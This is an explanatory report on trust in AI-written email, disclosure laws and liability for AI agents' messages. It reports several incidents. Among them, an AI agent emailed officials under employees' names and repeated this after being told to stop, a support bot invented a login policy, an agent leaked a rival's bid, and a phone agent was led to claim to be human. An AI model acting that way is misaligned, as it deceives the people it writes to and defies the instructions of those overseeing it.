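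In Karabelnicoff and Madsen's experiment, how much a strong argument helped depended on how reliable the sender was. If a ChatGPT sign-off made the sender seem unreliable, we would expect it to change the effect of the argument too, but they found no sign of this. Readers seem to have made a fixed deduction for ChatGPT and then weighed everything else as usual. However, an experiment of this size could miss a modest interaction between the sign-off and the strength of the argument, and the participants were predicting somebody else's reaction, which may differ from their own.

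Liu and colleagues asked people to rate twelve emails, from a question about growing tomatoes indoors to condolences for a dead pet. People had written all twelve, but the researchers varied the labels saying whether AI was involved. Under every label, including the AI-written one, readers trusted the more personal emails more, because they trusted someone who consoles a friend more than a stranger asking about tomatoes. This doesn't show that AI is less harmful in personal email. For that, the gap in trust between the human and AI labels would have to shrink as emails became more personal. In interviews, participants overwhelmingly rejected AI for highly personal messages.

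### The penalty for the mistake itself

Nearly all of these experiments used messages without any obvious mistakes. A customer who gets a wrong price from a chatbot could complain that the price was wrong or that no person wrote the email. To separate these complaints, an experiment needs four groups, one for each combination of a correct or incorrect message and a human or AI writer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that customers rate their trust in the sender at 5.5 out of 7 after a correct email written by a person, 5.3 after the same email written with AI help, and 4.5 after a person's email with a wrong price. AI help then lowers trust by 0.2, and the error lowers it by 1.0. If the two effects simply add up, an AI-assisted email with a wrong price should lead to a rating of 4.3. A rating of 3.8 would mean that customers judge the error more harshly when AI is involved, perhaps because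 they think the sender should have checked. A rating of 4.6 would mean that they partly excuse the sender.

None of the trust experiments described here varied both errors and whether participants knew AI was involved, so we can't tell from them which of these happens. The closest is Bluvstein and colleagues' third experiment on customer service chat, which varied whether the agent corrected a typo and whether participants knew the agent was a chatbot. However, it measured how human the agent seemed rather than trust, and a typo doesn't harm the customer.

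Mistakes also appear to hurt senders when no AI is involved. HR Dive reports that Coman and Cardon, citing earlier studies, say unprofessional grammar and editing mistakes undermine a manager's credibility and trustworthiness. In Queen and Boland's experiment, each typo lowered the rating of a potential housemate. AI editing removes such mistakes, so a manager with poor spelling might gain more trust from a clean email than he loses by admitting that AI edited it. But correct spelling may matter little to a customer whom an AI agent has billed for invented freight charges.

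In real cases, the penalty for a mistake is hard to separate from the penalty for using AI, because the recipient often learns about both at the same moment. For example, a chatbot's note left in the text is itself a mistake and also reveals the AI use. Public anger may also have another cause, such as the use of AI to write about a shooting.

### Imagined emails and real ones

Most of this evidence comes from people who judged a stranger in a made-up situation. Cardon and Coman's participants had to imagine that they had just met a difficult target, and Cao and Li's students had to imagine that they were teachers. A café that has bought bread from the same bakery for six years knows whether the bread arrives on time, and that record may matter far more than how the bakery writes its emails. But after such a long relationship, the café could also feel betrayed if it found out that AI wrote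 them. Reactions to a single message from an invented sender can't show which effect is stronger.

Experiments also try to make sure that people notice the AI. Even so, about a fifth of Sahebi and colleagues' participants in the two AI conditions got the authorship question wrong straight after reading the answer. People probably pay less attention in ordinary reading. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a short text about nutrition made no meaningful difference to how people rated it. Only about 42% of those who saw the labelled text reported that it had mentioned any source.

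If the same share of readers noticed a ChatGPT sign-off, and the 7-point loss applied only to them, the average loss would be about 3 points. This is a rough guess, since nutrition advice isn't email. The loss may also be smaller for text meant to inform. Lee cites a review of research on AI and news in which the ten studies that isolated the effect of disclosure showed no consistent fall in trust.

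Evidence from people who deal with each other is thin, though the chat partners in Hohenstein and colleagues' study did write to one another. Sahebi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Nkembuh of remote professional collaboration. In that study, AI-mediated communication reduced trust at first, but appropriate openness about the AI was associated with greater satisfaction in negotiations and stronger working relationships. The finding about openness is the opposite of what Schilke and Reimann's experiments would suggest, possibly because colleagues have time to see whether the work is any good, while participants in an experiment react only once.

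The University of Arizona's account of Schilke and Reimann's work leaves open whether the trust penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable. Studies from 2022 to 2026 have repeatedly found a penalty, but their messages and participants differ too much to show a trend.

None of these experiments recorded whether a real customer stopped ordering. A wholesaler could find out fairly cheaply by adding a line about AI to routine emails for a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves' orders six months later. Exposure would be much harder to study this way, because the firm would have to hide its AI use from customers and then arrange for them to find out.

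## Norms and law on disclosing AI use

Customers usually trust a sender somewhat less when told that AI wrote an email, so a sender concerned only with keeping that trust will often not disclose it. Whether she should disclose it anyway is a question of both manners and law. As of December 2026, the main laws cover AI agents that write to people on their own. They mostly don't apply to a clerk who reads an AI draft and sends it under her own name. Some American states protect only consumers, so a business that hears from a supplier's AI agent may have no right to be told that it is AI.

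### Whose judgment and whose effort

The main argument for disclosure is that recipients are entitled to know whose judgment and effort went into a message. Suppose a wholesaler emails a shop, "We can't go below $17.35 a lamp." The shop's buyer assumes that someone considered her request and turned it down. If an AI agent wrote the sentence from a price list, nobody considered her request, and a phone call to the sales manager might get her a better price. She can't tell whether the call is worth making unless she knows whether a person or an AI turned her down.

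The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give a similar reason for the EU's disclosure rule. People who know they are dealing with an AI can make informed decisions, avoid relying on it too much and adjust how far they trust it.

Effort matters because readers treat it as a sign of how serious the sender is. MIT Sloan describes an experiment in which some employers had an AI tool to draft their job posts. Among employers without the tool, those who spent more time on a post typically wrote a longer one and got more applicants. Wiles, discussing the results, says applicants assume that an employer who writes a long, detailed post is serious about the job. The AI-drafted posts were all about the same length, and those that employers spent the least time on attracted more applicants. An applicant could therefore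 waste time on an employer who is barely interested, even if everything in the post is true.

Some people argue for disclosure without citing such a loss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill on bots, quotes the bill's author, Assembly Member Wilson, who believes Californians have "a right to know who—or what—they are interacting with online". Such a right is harder to defend for routine mail. If a café's order for 14 loaves is correct, the bakery loses very little by not knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it.

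### Spellcheckers, signatures and honest senders

People don't add "spelling corrected by software" to their emails, and hardly anyone would want to read it. They don't disclose machine translation or suggested replies either. This is a good argument against disclosing AI use when AI only polishes a person's text. If a purchasing manager asks a chatbot to soften her note to a late supplier, she has already decided to complain and knows what the supplier promised, so a label would tell the supplier nothing useful. The argument is weaker when the reader cares mostly about the wording, as in an apology.

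Labelling every polished email could also make labels useless. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", in which people stop paying attention to notices they see all the time. If a clerk's inbox is full of emails labelled as AI-assisted because a chatbot corrected their punctuation, she will probably overlook the label on an email from an unsupervised AI agent.

Another reply is that the sender adopts the text. A manager who signs a letter her secretary wrote makes it her own, and nobody calls that dishonest. On this view, a founder who reads an AI-written pitch, agrees with it and sends it has nothing to disclose.

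Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, disagrees. Willison (2026) quotes a post from May in which Graham complains that many founders now email him in "a hard-hitting journalistic style" that no founder used before. He writes that he has never knowingly finished reading an email "signed by a human but written by AI", and that it feels like being lied to. He also thinks less of the sender, who either can't write well unaided or feels that they can't.

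The secretary comparison doesn't fully answer him. An investor reads a founder's email partly to judge the founder. By adopting the text, the founder takes responsibility for its claims about revenue, but the prose is still poor evidence of how she thinks. A buyer who wants a delivery date doesn't have this problem, because all she needs is someone who will stand by the date.

The word "knowingly" is a weakness in Graham's policy, because he can stop reading only the emails he recognises as AI-written. He may have finished many others without noticing. He may also have stopped reading an email from a founder who really does write like a magazine. Even readers who use AI every day sometimes mistake human writing for AI.

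To adopt a draft as their own, a person also has to read it. A clerk who approves sixty drafts in a morning may approve a refusal without looking at the buyer's request. The buyer then wrongly believes that someone considered the price she proposed, just as she would if an AI agent had sent the email on its own. The case for disclosing AI use in drafts that a person approves therefore depends on how carefully that person checked them and on whether the reader is judging the facts or the writer.

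The remaining reply is that honest senders pay a price. The experiments on trust mostly support this. But the benefit of a label goes largely to other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents write 40 of the 100 emails in a clerk's inbox and label half of them. That leaves 80 unlabelled emails, of which 20 come from agents, so an unlabelled email has a

20 ÷ 80 = 25%

chance of being an agent's. If agents label 36 of their 40 emails, the chance falls to 4 ÷ 64, or about 6%. People who write their own emails gain, because an unlabelled message becomes good evidence of a person. A single firm that starts labelling bears the whole cost of its own labels and barely changes these figures. This seems a better argument for a rule that binds everybody than for silence.

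None of these replies works well for an agent that sends email on its own, because the agent does more than correct a person's text and nobody reads the message before it goes out. A firm could argue that it adopted all of the agent's emails in advance by switching it on. That argument may help decide who pays for a wrong price, but the buyer would still be mistaken if she thought someone had considered her request.

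### Luna's applicants and Mona's colleagues

When Luna recruited staff for Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, it did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Telling them at the start might put off good candidates before they had heard about the job. But the best argument for doing so is that applicants unwilling to work for an AI manager would want to know before they spent time on an interview.

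A policy of disclosing AI use when asked helps only people who already suspect it. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, people who were told nothing about an email's origin showed no sign of suspecting AI. Some of Luna's applicants may have guessed from its voice on the phone, but someone who saw only a written message would have had little reason to ask.

PYMNTS reports that Mona, the AI agent at Andon Labs' Stockholm café, wrote to the alcohol licensing department under employees' names, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. After being told to stop, it did so again under another colleague's name.

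Using employees' names is worse than sending an email with no disclosure. An official who reads an unsigned email may wonder who wrote it, but Mona's emails misled officials about the author. The employees had not adopted the text as their own, and an official who phoned one of them might have reached someone who knew nothing about the email. If Mona was right about response times, the names sped up replies because officials thought a person was waiting.

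Mona's second attempt also suggests that instructions alone are a poor safeguard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a WIRED test in which a phone agent from Bland AI played a caller from a dermatology office. The agent had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but the testers easily got it to claim to be human. A firm would do better to have its mail software add a fixed notice to everything the agent sends. The model then couldn't omit the notice, although it could still contradict it in the text above.

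### A labelled email that nobody wanted

On Christmas Day 2025 an AI agent emailed Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. The email gave the sender's name as "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" and ended with a notice that he was interacting with an AI system and that conversations with it were public by default. Pike responded with obscenities on social media and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry.

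Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, traced the email through the logs of AI Village, a project of the non-profit organisation Sage. Sage gives AI agents computers, email accounts and a goal, which that day was to do random acts of kindness. The agent found Pike's address in a public record of code changes. It entered the address, subject and body in three separate sessions, then sent the email in a fourth.

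The agent's disclosure was about as open as anyone could ask for, but it didn't help. Pike was angry at the AI industry and at being thanked by a machine. Willison objected, as he later did to Mona's emails, that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. A label lets the recipient ignore the email sooner, but it doesn't answer either objection, and a sales agent that openly emails 10,000 strangers is still a nuisance.

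The label also misled some people about who was responsible. Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which made the model but had no part in the experiment. The email did name AI Village, though less prominently than the model. A business should put its own name first, since the customer needs to know whom to complain to and probably doesn't care which model wrote the message.

Sage's agents had earlier sent about 300 emails in two weeks to charities and games journalists, mostly at addresses the agents had invented. Most of the emails contained factual errors. After the complaints, AI Village's co-creator Adam Binksmith told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* that Binksmith still thinks it is valuable to watch how agents pursue open-ended goals.

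### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which includes the duty to disclose an AI agent, has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending regulation came into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. It left the disclosure duty on schedule.

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires the *provider* of an AI system to design it so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is an AI, at the latest when the first interaction begins. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The duty does not apply where it is obvious that the system is an AI. The European Commission reads this exception as covering only cases with almost no doubt, so people's general awareness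 that chatbots exist is not enough.

The guidelines explicitly apply the disclosure rule to agents that manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. People who receive messages at work, such as a bakery's clerk, have the same protection as private customers. The rule doesn't cover an agent that exchanges messages only with another company's agent. If the provider can't predict who will read the messages, it must design the agent to disclose itself whenever a human reader is reasonably likely.

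The Commission gives an AI label at the top of an email as an example of a proper notice. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but riskier exchanges, including complaints and financial advice, probably need reminders. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it. Luna's policy would therefore not meet the EU requirement, because answering a question is only part of the duty.

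A draft that a person reviews is normally exempt from disclosure. The European Commission's guidelines exclude replies that are "properly reviewed and sent by humans" who are the recipient's main contact, but the mere possibility of human review isn't enough. The guidelines don't define how much checking is proper in correspondence. A clerk who reads each draft and checks the price clearly qualifies, but one who clicks "approve" sixty times may not.

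A firm that buys an agent and uses it unchanged is normally a *deployer*, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. The duties they do have concern emotion recognition, biometric sorting, deepfakes and text published to inform the public. The Commission gives professional correspondence as an example of text that is not published. So if a wholesaler rents an agent that sends unlabelled emails, the company that sells the agent has broken Article 50(1). If the wholesaler built the agent itself, it is the provider and is responsible.

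The law is less clear if the seller includes a label and the wholesaler switches it off. A company that modifies a system and puts it into service under its own name can become a provider, but hiding one line of text may not be enough of a modification. Consumer law might apply instead.

Article 50(2) also affects email. It requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make a means of detecting the mark available. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Correcting grammar, light polishing and translation need no mark, but rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning does. The purchasing manager's softened note is a borderline case, but it probably needs a mark if the chatbot turned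 her refusal into a maybe.

The chatbot's maker has to add the mark, but the manager doesn't have to mention it, and her supplier won't see it unless he runs a detection tool. A mark stored in a file's hidden data would disappear when she pasted the text into an email. One built into the choice of words might survive, though a 40-word email has little room for it. If marks do survive, recipients could check for them instead of guessing from the style.

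The maximum fine under Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is *lower*. A small software company with a turnover of €2 million therefore faces at most

3% × €2,000,000 = €60,000

while a group with a turnover of €1 billion faces up to €30 million. These are ceilings, and authorities have to consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate.

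The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

Mona's emails to the licensing department, which PYMNTS had covered by May 2026, were sent before Article 50 applied. The same emails today would probably break it, because the official is a natural person, the agent writes to her directly, and using a colleague's name hides that the sender is an AI. Calling the café an experiment wouldn't help much, because the act's exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. If Andon Labs built the agent and put it into use under its own name, it would be the provider.

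### California's bot law

California's law is older and much narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, in force since July 2019, covers the use of bots to communicate online with people in California. Using a bot is unlawful only if the user intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message and thereby encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear and conspicuous disclosure protects the user from liability.

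A wholesaler whose agent sends honest quotes for lamps under the name "Sam" probably wouldn't break this law, because it isn't deceiving the buyer about the lamps, even if it might be misleading her about Sam. If the agent invented a rival bidder to hurry her, and the wholesaler knew, the wholesaler would be much closer to a breach. An error such as a made-up freight charge is not knowing deception.

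It is also doubtful whether the law covers email. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". "Online" means appearing on a public-facing website, application or social network. A private email doesn't obviously appear on any of these, although a chat window on a shop's website does. If a clerk approves and sends every AI draft, the account's actions are the result of a person, so the law doesn't apply. The definition of a person includes companies, so business customers have the same protection as consumers.

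Luna's silence towards applicants would be hard to challenge under this law. Hiring isn't clearly a sale of goods or services, and the law punishes silence about being an AI only if it is meant to deceive.

According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), private individuals can't sue under the bot law, but violations can carry penalties of up to $2,500 each under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

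Wilson's bill, AB 410, would have removed the need to prove intent. As amended, the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025) would have required anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously to ensure that the bot identified itself as a bot in its first message and answered questions about its identity truthfully. The penalty would have been $1,000 per violation. Luna would probably have had to change its policy, at least when writing to applicants through an online service. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

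### Utah, Maine and Colorado

Like Luna's policy, the Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025) requires disclosure when someone asks. It applies to suppliers that use generative AI to interact with a person in a consumer transaction. The person must make a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether she is dealing with a human or an AI. "Is this really Sam?" might not be clear enough, since a customer could write that to a human whose email seemed odd.

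A rule that requires disclosure only when someone asks is easy to follow and avoids unwanted notices, but it doesn't inform people who never suspect AI use. Visible mistakes could matter a good deal under such a rule. A customer who receives three contradictory delivery dates is more likely to ask whether AI wrote the messages, and the business must then tell her.

If a clerk reviews the draft and sends it, the customer is arguably interacting with the clerk, and "a human" would be a truthful answer. Utah's law doesn't mention reviewed drafts, so this is an interpretation. As enacted in 2025, the law allowed fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The legislature amended the law in 2026 but kept the duty to answer. A firm accused of breaking the state's consumer law also can't defend itself by saying that an AI made the statement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's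 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), Utah's AI act expires in July 2027 unless legislators extend it.

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" to deal with a consumer in a way that may mislead a reasonable person into thinking she is engaging with a human, unless the consumer receives clear and conspicuous notice. This applies even if the consumer doesn't ask. The wording is broad enough to cover email, where a signature such as "Sam, Customer Care" under an AI agent's message could mislead.

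The Maine law applies regardless of what the sender intended. It doesn't seem to cover an AI draft that a clerk reads and sends, because the consumer is right to think she is dealing with a human. A violation counts as a breach of the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. *Maine's New AI Transparency Law*, by the compliance company CompliancePoint, gives the maximum penalty as $1,000, although the section of the law itself contains no figure.

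Colorado's AI Act of 2024 included a similar duty to tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI system, unless a reasonable person would find it obvious. Legislators later postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026. A firm with customers there should check the text now in force, not the version passed in 2024.

### Deception under the FTC Act

No general US federal law requires businesses to label AI-written email. But Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, whatever technology a firm uses. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices.

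Whether AI use is material depends on the message. Few people would cancel an order for lamps because an AI agent confirmed it, but a customer who pays extra for advice from a named specialist might well cancel if the specialist never saw the file. An email that claims "our specialist has reviewed your case" is false if no specialist did, so the firm could be in legal trouble for the statement even if no rule covers AI.

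Human review therefore doesn't automatically protect a firm, though it usually does under Article 50. A false claim is still false after a clerk approves the draft. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, so a corner shop may have protection that it lacks under Utah and Maine law. The FTC generally can't fine a firm for a first breach of section 5. It usually seeks an order to stop the practice, and breaking that order can lead to civil penalties.

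### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Companies that provide products or services based on generative AI must tell users in advance that they use AI, and must label the output. The maximum fine for failing to give the advance notice is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

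The duty to disclose AI use falls on companies that offer AI to others. A Seoul wholesaler with a support chatbot on its website offers its customers an AI service, so it has to tell them they are using AI. A clerk who drafts an email with someone else's chatbot is a user of AI herself, so she shouldn't need to add a notice to a draft she has reviewed. An AI agent that emails suppliers is harder to classify, because a supplier who receives an order isn't obviously the user of an AI service.

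### Letters from doctors

Rules for particular professions can be stricter than those for ordinary business. Since January 2025, California has required clinics and doctors' offices to put a disclaimer at the start of AI-generated emails and letters about a patient's clinical information. These messages must also include instructions for reaching a human. Appointment reminders and bills are exempt.

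The disclaimer isn't necessary if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption puts the adoption argument into law but adds a condition that ordinary business rules lack. The reviewer must be qualified to notice a wrong dose, whereas a wholesaler can let anyone approve quotes.

Utah requires people in regulated occupations to disclose prominently when a client is interacting with generative AI, even if the client doesn't ask. A 2025 law limits this requirement to high-risk interactions.

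### One supplier's email under each rule

Suppose a wholesaler emails a shop to confirm an order of 48 lamps for $857.32, with delivery on Thursday. The email is signed "Sam, Sales". In the first version, Sam wrote it and a chatbot improved the grammar. In the second, AI wrote it and Sam checked the figures before sending it. In the third, an AI agent sent it and Sam doesn't exist. The table shows whether each rule requires a visible notice, assuming the rule applies where the shop is and the wholesaler states the figures honestly.

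| Rule | AI polished Sam's text | Sam approved an AI draft | An agent sent it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | No | No, if Sam properly reviewed it | Yes, and the agent's provider is responsible |
| California's bot law | No | No | Probably not, without an intent to deceive about the content |
| Utah | No | No | No, unless the buyer is a consumer and asks |
| Maine | No | No | No, unless the buyer is a consumer |
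| FTC Act | No | No | Probably not, unless the invented Sam affects the shop's decision |
| South Korea | No | No | Unclear |

The shop's buyer has a clear right to know about AI use only in the EU, and only for the third email. If the wholesaler is American and its customer is in Lyon, the agent's provider may still have to comply with the AI Act, which covers foreign providers whose systems produce output for use in the EU.

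The answers change if someone in Maine orders the lamps for her own house. The agent's email then needs a clear notice that it isn't from a human, because the name "Sam" would lead a reasonable customer to think it was. In Utah, the wholesaler would have to disclose this only if she asked. If she asked and the agent replied that Sam was human, the wholesaler would be breaking the law even if the price and delivery date were right.

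A wholesaler that sells in all these places could have its software put this notice at the top of every email an agent sends: "This message was written and sent by an AI agent for Harlow Lighting. Call this number to reach a person." It could leave Sam's own emails alone, including the ones a chatbot helped him write. Many customers who have no legal right to the notice would get it, but the wholesaler wouldn't have to work out which buyers are consumers. A buyer who found a wrong freight charge would also know to call the number instead of asking the agent to check its own work.

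## Who answers for a message an AI sent

When an AI agent emails a customer the wrong price, the firm may have to honour that price, the customer may blame the software, and the clerk whose name is on the email may look careless. Legal responsibility, blame and damage to reputation can fall on different parties. Customers and colleagues decide for themselves whose fault it was and whether to trust the sender next time, whatever a court decides about who owes money.

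### The startup that named a rival bidder

In November 2025, Sridhar Vembu, the founder of Zoho, received a cold email from a startup founder about a possible acquisition. The email named another bidder and gave its offer price. Vembu then received a second email from the startup's "browser AI agent", which apologised for disclosing confidential information about other discussions and added, "it was my fault as the AI agent."

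This account is based on Vembu's own post on X. The Week's *"It was my fault" AI agent leaks biz secrets to Zoho's Vembu*, a news agency report on the post, names neither the startup nor the rival bidder, so outsiders can't check the account. Some readers suspected that a person had leaked the bid on purpose and then blamed a machine, which a founder could have done by sending the same two emails.

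The leak alone was poor evidence of AI, because human sellers sometimes reveal a competing offer as a risky negotiating tactic. The apology identified the agent because it said an AI was responsible.

By calling the information confidential, the agent also made things worse for the startup, because it suggested that the rival bid was real. Until then, Vembu could have dismissed the bid as a bluff, since sellers have an obvious reason to invent one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that Zoho would have paid up to $14 million and the rival had offered $10 million. If Vembu believed the rival's figure, he could offer slightly more than $10 million and save almost $4 million. If he had planned to offer $8 million, the leak might have helped the startup, but a founder would want to decide for herself whether to take that risk.

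Vembu also learned from the apology that the startup let software with access to its deal talks write to outsiders, apparently with nobody checking. If the startup had promised the rival bidder confidentiality, the bidder could now cite the apology as a written admission.

The agent's claim that it was at fault doesn't shift any legal responsibility away from the startup. The actuary Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that no jurisdiction treats AI agents as legal persons and that the law attributes their actions to their owners.

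### Sam's login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming tool from the company Anysphere, found that switching devices logged them out. When they asked customer support, "Sam" emailed back that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that "Sam" was an AI support bot that had made up the policy.

The email was hard to doubt because the logouts were real and the policy explained them. Users posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, and some announced that they were cancelling. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* quotes one who ran ten machines at once and refused to buy ten subscriptions. That customer objected to the policy itself, which would have been just as annoying if a human had invented it. Others complained that Cursor had not been open about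 using a bot. Nobody seems to have published a count of the cancellations, so it's unclear which complaint led to more of them.

Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell replied on Reddit under his own name that the company had no such policy. He blamed a "front-line AI support bot" and apologised. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, reports that he also refunded the developer who raised the issue and said the company now labelled AI replies in its support email. The logouts came from a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections.

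Goldman thought the response looked like "too little, too late". But the damage to the company doesn't seem to have lasted. In April investors were reportedly discussing a valuation of nearly $10 billion, and by December it was $29 billion, according to *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025). By then Truell was telling a conference that an AI help desk handled 80% of his employees' support tickets. A valuation mostly reflects how investors rate the product, though, and some customers may have left for good.

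### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

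Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity". He rejected the argument and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

That didn't make the airline automatically liable. Moffatt's case was one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

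- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- What the chatbot told Moffatt was untrue or misleading.
- Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- Moffatt lost money as a result.

The airline lost despite the link to the correct page, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. A passenger who relied on a chatbot's offer of a free first-class ticket to anywhere would probably find it harder to show that the reliance was reasonable.

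Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. His calculation contains two addition errors. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, which makes $1,640.36, but he used $1,630.36. The reduced outward fare of $380, with charges of $62.12 and tax of $22.11, makes $464.23, but he used $474.23. The damages should have been $670.88, so Moffatt got $20 too little. Each total is off by $10 because one digit is wrong, the same pattern Levy and Geva found in language models' addition errors. Nothing suggests that AI had any part in the decision, so a person can evidently make this kind of mistake twice in one calculation.

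The ruling doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a website chatbot that Moffatt used weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

### Two rulings from 2026

Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm has since reached a similar result. It held a medical practice liable for what the chatbot on its website told consumers and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the two cases as early signs that judges will apply the same standards to a chatbot's statements as to any other content on a company's site.

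The Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided in favour of an AI developer, but the facts were different. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a user named Liang who asked an AI platform about a university and got the wrong location for its main campus. The chatbot insisted it was right and offered to bet 100,000 yuan. The court held that the promise didn't express any legal intent and that the developer wasn't liable.

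Air Canada's chatbot was telling a customer about the airline's own refunds, and Cursor's was telling subscribers about Cursor's own login rules. A customer has much better reason to treat those answers as the company's word than the answer from Liang's chatbot, which was responding to a general question about somebody else's university.

None of the three rulings concerns an email that an AI agent sent by itself, but a court that holds a firm to its chatbot's answer would probably hold it to the same answer in an email. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company has to honour contracts that its human agent signs in its name, and on this view it shouldn't be able to avoid that duty by giving the job to software.

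Whether a firm has to honour an unauthorised promise may depend on *apparent authority*. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains that actual authority is what the business allowed its chatbot to do, while apparent authority is what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do. Suppose a wholesaler's agent may give discounts of up to 12% but offers a shop 20%. The shop's buyer can't see the limit, and the wholesaler has put the agent in charge of quotes. She therefore has a decent argument that the 20% stands, but she would have a poor one if the agent had offered 95%.

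The article also describes a British shop whose AI chat assistant gave a customer an invalid discount code. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained the mistake. Many disputes of this size presumably end that way, which is one reason there are so few rulings.

### Contracts made by electronic agents

In most American states, a firm can agree to an order without any human there seeing it, under a law that long predates language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted it. Section 14 lets electronic agents form a contract with each other or with a person, even if no individual reviewed what they did. The business shows its intention by setting up the agent and using it.

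If a café's AI agent emails a bakery an order for 40 loaves, the order is the café's, just as if a clerk had typed it. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the emails form an agreement and on what terms.

Under the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, which enacts section 10 of UETA, an individual can undo the effect of her own error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return or destroy what she received, and not have benefited from it.

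Suppose the bakery's clerk means to quote the café's agent $4.10 a loaf but types $1.40, and the agent accepts without asking her to confirm. This rule may let her out of the deal. But if the café's agent orders 400 loaves instead of 40, the rule doesn't help the café, because no individual made the error. The café has to rely on the general law of mistake, or on a checking procedure that both sides had agreed to and the bakery ignored.

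In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood read section 10 more generously, suggesting that it lets customers reverse a purchase their own shopping agent got wrong, such as 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. That reading doesn't fit the wording well, since the agent, not the customer, made the mistake. Their practical advice, to let people review a purchase before it becomes final, is sensible on either reading.

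### Mistakes too obvious to exploit

The general law of mistake gives the café some protection. Stern and Greenwood set out the rule from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. A party may be able to escape a contract if she was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake seriously hurt her and she did not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

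A bakery that gets an order for 4,000 loaves from a café that normally takes 14 has reason to know that something is wrong, so it can't safely bake them all and bill the café. An order for 40 is harder to judge, because the café might be hosting a party. The outdated lamp price that saved a shop $18.28 looks so ordinary that the wholesaler would probably have to honour it.

Stern and Greenwood give the example of an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent's booking note mentioned the conference in Texas.

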